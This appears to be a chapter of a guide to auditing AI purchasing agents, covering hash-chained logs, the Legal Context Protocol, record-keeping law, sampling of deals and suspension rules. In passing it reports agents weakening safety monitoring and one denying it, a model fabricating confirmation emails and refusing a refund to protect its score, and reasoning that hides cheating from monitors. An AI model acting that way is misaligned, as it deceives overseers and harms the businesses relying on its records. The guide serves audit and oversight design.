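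Without the fingerprints, an auditor would see a successful check followed by an order and might find nothing wrong. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) identifies the same gap in deals between companies' agents. In its proposed design, every check and acceptance identifies the exact version of the offer it concerns, so approval of earlier terms can't carry over to revised ones. The ordering system could have prevented this loss by refusing any order whose check cited a different offer.

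### Revealing changes to the log

Somebody embarrassed by the rollers might later edit the 9:41 entry so that it cites offer B. Chained hashes reveal such edits. The fingerprints in the record are hashes, like those in AP2's mandates. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

- hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the function that calculates the hash. With invented, shortened hashes, the edit has this effect:

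| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Offer A arrives | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Terms check passes | e04b | 19d7 |
| Offer B arrives | a926 | 5f30 |
| Agent submits offer B | 3b8d | c2a1 |

An administrator with full control of the log could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain that looks valid. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash every hour to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash and the time. If the service signed 3b8d at 11:00 and the log now has c2a1 at that point, the log must have changed since. The outside record also shows whether someone has cut timestamped entries off the end. But a new entry can still be changed without detection until the next timestamp, which may be up to an hour later.

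Hashes can't restore the original text, so the company also needs a second copy in separate storage that blocks deletions until a set date and that neither the purchasing staff nor the software vendor can alter. The agent needs permission to add log entries, but it must not be able to change or delete existing ones or control the logging system, because agents can weaken the systems that monitor them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases in October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding tasks. One of the agents then wrongly denied having done so.

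None of these methods can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon fabricated confirmation emails in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. A hash chain would have protected those emails from later changes but would not have revealed that they were fake. The log should therefore take each fact directly from its source, such as emails from the mail server and payment confirmations from the bank.

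A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The company can find missing entries by checking its bank statements for payments that have no matching request in the log.

### Why a model's written reasoning isn't proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company should store it when the provider supplies it. In the vending simulation, Argon wrote in its reasoning that it should ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its balance and final score. An auditor who read that would know to check all the other refund requests. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers monitoring written reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

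But a model can act for a reason that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was separate from Argon's own training and from any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
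- Words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%.
- The share of cheating that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. Someone who read only the first run's reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors for this reason. A company that keeps adjusting its purchasing agent until the explanations look acceptable could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

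According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. That limit is less reassuring for purchasing, since buying rollers is not a hard task. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody had measured when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

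Rerunning a decision gives better evidence of why the agent made it than the agent's written reason does. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose a supplier for its fast delivery. The company can give the same model the stored input 50 times with the delivery dates swapped, then repeat the test with the quotes in a different order. If the model switches suppliers only when the chosen supplier's quote no longer comes first, the quote's position probably mattered more than the delivery date. These tests show how the software tends to behave, but they don't prove what caused the original choice. The company can run them only if it stored the full input and can still run the same model.

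### The Legal Context Protocol

A supplier may change its standard terms after a sale, so the version in the buyer's log may differ from the one now on the supplier's website. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard launched in June 2026, lets both sides prove which version applied. The American Arbitration Association, which handles commercial disputes outside court, runs it jointly with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

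A purchase works like this:

1. The supplier publishes a small file at a standard web address, with a link to its terms.
2. The agent downloads the terms for the purchase and checks their hash against the one the supplier quoted.
3. If they match, the agent pays, and the hash goes into the payment record.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

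Suppliers can adopt much less than this. Under a draft from before the launch, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the only required field is the link to the terms. Hashes and signatures are optional. A company that hears that a supplier "supports" the protocol should therefore ask which of its four levels the supplier uses. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* explains what each adds:

| Level | What it adds | What remains open |
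|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known address | Which version applied |
| 2 | A hash of the terms | Whether the buyer agreed to them |
| 3 | The buyer's signature | Whether the signer had authority |
| 4 | An agreed way to resolve disputes | Whether a particular court will enforce it |

The American Arbitration Association says the Legal Context Protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol also doesn't record the goods delivered. The draft's *In Practice* gives an invented case in which an agent buys a $185,000 MRI scanner and the supplier delivers the wrong equipment. The hash can settle which return terms apply, but the hospital still needs its own evidence of what it received.

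The association calls the protocol "not a checkpoint" and says it neither slows nor blocks a deal, contradicting PYMNTS, which described it as halting high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The halt comes from separate rules that a buyer can add. Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* recommends such rules but doesn't require them, and warns that a buyer who signs terms automatically without them lets the seller decide what the buyer commits to. Its proposed checks read fixed fields, such as the amount and jurisdiction, and ignore the body of the terms. This protects the checks from instructions hidden in the text, but they would also miss a three-year renewal that appeared only there.

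Terms can also change between purchases. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent, warns that an agent may keep dealing under old terms while its principal's legal exposure grows. The draft protocol recommends keeping a copy of the supplier's file for no more than 24 hours. The terms could still change in that time, so the agent should check the hash at every purchase.

Other standards cover different parts of the record. AP2's signed payment mandates record what the buyer authorised. SCITT, a standard for logs that accept new entries but no changes, gives each entry a receipt proving that it is in the log. The receipt does not show whether anyone had authority to make the entry. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal, would add a receipt for a named person's approval.

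A company that combines these standards still has to link the records. Luitel suggests giving each job a random reference number that every company involved stores with its records. The number would contain no personal details, and a signed authorisation would connect it to the limits the user had approved. Agreeing on a shared number is much easier than persuading every supplier to adopt the same logging system.

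### When two companies' records conflict

Suppose the buyer's log shows an acceptance at 10:16 and the supplier's log shows a withdrawal of the offer at 10:15. If the two clocks differ by two minutes, these times don't establish who acted first. An acceptance that contains the hash of offer B must have come after offer B existed, but the hash can't show whether the withdrawal reached the buyer before the buyer accepted. The companies should agree in their contract which system's clock counts and when a withdrawal takes effect.

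If no reply arrives by an order's deadline, the buyer can't tell whether the supplier confirmed the order, because a confirmation sent just before the deadline may have been delayed. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, the buyer keeps the money reserved until it receives a confirmation or a signed refusal, so a long network failure could tie up its budget.

If both companies sign the same final terms and each keeps a copy with both signatures, those copies can settle most arguments about price or quantity. The copies can't prove that the supplier set the goods aside, because a company that controls its own system can sign a false statement.

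Confidentiality limits how much either side can share. Eberhardt and Habiba work through the case of an airline booking stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Each hotel is allowed to see only its own negotiation, so only the airline can reconstruct all three. A hotel that suspects unfair treatment would need an independent auditor to compare the three records.

Sharing a hash instead of the document doesn't always keep the document secret. If the document contains only a price up to $50,000, there are only 5 million possibilities, counted in cents, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them within seconds to find the match. The company should add a long random number to the price before hashing it, and reveal both only to the person deciding a dispute. It also needs to decide what to share before sharing anything, since it can't delete copies that others have kept.

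Eberhardt and Habiba have run only part of their system, in a test environment under one operator, and they haven't measured whether a shared record works better than well-kept separate ones. For ordinary roller orders, a signed purchase order, a signed confirmation and a protected log on each side are probably enough.

### What the law requires

No general law yet specifies what private companies must log when an agent buys something, but older rules on accounts and contracts still apply. The US Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the securities regulator to keep accurate books in reasonable detail. They must also have controls giving reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". Because authorization can be general, managers can set limits in advance instead of approving each purchase, but the company still has to show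 that the limits worked. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess its financial controls every year, and outside auditors test them at larger companies.

How long to keep records depends on the country and the document. Germany's Commercial Code generally requires companies to keep business letters for six years and the invoices that support their accounts for eight. An agent's emails about a deal would probably count as business letters. In most US states, a buyer or seller of goods has four years to sue, usually counted from delivery, so deleting the record of a negotiation after one year could leave the company without evidence. Emails also contain salespeople's names and other personal data, which European privacy law doesn't allow companies to keep longer than they need.

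Public bodies have stricter duties. For contracts above certain values, the EU's 2014 procurement directive requires them to document every stage, including communications with bidders and internal deliberations, and to keep, for at least three years after the award, enough records to justify their decisions. They must treat bidders equally, and in an ordinary open competition they may not negotiate at all. A public body that let an agent negotiate with one bidder could therefore break the law even if it got a better price and kept a complete log. US federal agencies can generally sign contracts only through officials with written authority, so an agent can prepare a deal but can't sign it.

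It is a common claim that the EU AI Act treats negotiation agents as high-risk. The Act's own list doesn't support this. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither buying goods nor negotiating with suppliers appears there. An agent could still qualify because of a particular task:

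- It selects individual freelancers, which may count as recruitment or access to self-employment.
- It assesses the creditworthiness of a supplier who is an individual.
- It serves as a safety component in running a power or water network.

The Act also treats some AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, as high-risk. An agent that buys rollers for a machine isn't part of the machine, so this rule wouldn't usually apply to it.

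EU rules will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies using them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the Annex III areas and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even for high-risk systems, six months would be too short for most contract disputes. A separate rule, which already applies to ordinary agents, requires that people dealing directly with an AI system be told so unless it is obvious. This would include a supplier's sales clerk answering an agent's emails.

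Luitel reports on a more specific proposal in the US Congress, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that authority. It wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST's initial work on agent identity is limited to agents operating inside one organisation, so it won't soon resolve conflicts between a buyer's log and a supplier's.

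### Sampling closed deals

Even with a complete log, someone has to review the deals to find the bad ones. Checking all 4,000 of the invented company's deals would cost $240,000 a year, so it has to check a sample. As with test trials, the chance of finding at least one bad deal in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the share of deals that are bad.

If 0.5% of deals are bad, checking 200 finds at least one only 63% of the time. The company would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance. Those figures assume that the checker recognises every bad deal. If the checker misses 30% of them, the odds get worse:

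| Deals checked | Cost at $60 each | Chance of finding one with a perfect checker | Chance if the checker catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $12,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 600 | $36,000 | 95% | 88% |
| 900 | $54,000 | 99% | 96% |

Measuring the failure rate is harder than finding one bad deal. If the company checks 600 deals and finds three bad ones, its best estimate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1.5%.

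Spreading the checks over the year catches widespread faults sooner. If reviewers check 12 deals a week, a fault that spoils one deal in five has a 93% chance of turning up in the first week. A fault that spoils one in 200 would take about 17 weeks to find on average.

The company can find more bad deals with the same number of checks by concentrating on risky purchases. In the earlier example with a 1% failure rate, 24 of the year's 40 bad deals were among the 400 with new suppliers or doubtful data. If nobody had reviewed those 400 deals beforehand, checking 200 of them would find about 12 bad ones, while checking 200 chosen at random from all purchases would find about two. The company should still check some ordinary orders, because otherwise its checks would miss any new fault in them.

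A mixed sample needs reweighting before anyone quotes an overall rate. Suppose the company checks 100 deals from each group, and finds six bad ones in the risky group and one in the ordinary group. Dividing seven by 200 gives 3.5%, which is far too high because risky deals make up half the sample but only a tenth of the purchases. The correct estimate is:

- (400 × 6% + 3,600 × 1%) ÷ 4,000 = 1.5%

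Auditors also weight samples by value. To select about 200 deals from $48 million of spending, they can pick every 240,000th dollar and check the deal it belongs to. A $48,000 deal then has a 20% chance of selection and a $12,000 deal has a 5% chance. The $40 seal that could stop the production line would almost never be selected, so the company has to add such items to the sample separately.

Ordinary software should select deals for review after they close, so that neither the agent nor the vendor knows in advance which ones the company will check. Some of the sample should come from bank payments and some from the log, because a sample drawn only from the log would miss any deal that wasn't recorded there. The company should also check a few negotiations that ended without a deal, because a review of purchases won't show whether the agent turned away good suppliers.

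The person checking a deal should compare it with the original request, an independent price and the delivery record before reading the agent's explanation. Reading the explanation first might persuade them that a poor deal was sensible. After delivery, they also need to recheck some deals that seemed fine, because the paperwork won't show that a part doesn't fit.

### Warning signs and suspension

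Software can look for warning signs in every deal, at almost no cost:

- Prices rise compared with published indexes or rival quotes.
- More deals close just below the $50,000 limit.
- One supplier wins much more often after a software update.
- The agent gives up refunds or warranties more often.
- The approved terms and the accepted terms have different hashes.
- The log contains gaps, or payments appear without a matching request.

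Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A supplier may win more often because it lowered its prices, so someone should look into the cause before accusing the supplier or stopping the agent. The last two are more serious because they mean a control has failed or the company can't trust its record.

The company should decide beforehand which findings suspend unreviewed buying, since a manager who has just seen good savings figures may be tempted to explain a bad result away. The invented company, which checks about 50 deals a month, might use these rules:

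| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One ordinary bad deal | Correct it and search the log for the same cause |
| Two bad deals in one month's sample | Suspend unreviewed buying in the affected classes and investigate |
| Eight bad deals in a year's random sample of 600 | Require a person's approval for each deal until the rate falls |
| One unauthorised commitment | Suspend unreviewed buying in that class immediately |
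| A broken hash chain or unexplained missing entry | Suspend all unreviewed buying immediately |

If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a month's sample would contain two bad deals by chance about once every three years. A year's sample of 600 would contain eight bad deals in only about 1% of years. Eight in 600 is a failure rate of 1.3%, close to the 1.4% at which human review begins to pay for itself if reviewers catch 70% of bad deals.

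During a suspension, people and fixed reorder rules can handle the purchases while someone searches the log for related cases. After the roller dispute, for example, the company could list every order whose terms check cites an offer other than the one accepted. That search takes minutes and covers all 4,000 deals. It might also find some rollers that the company can still return.
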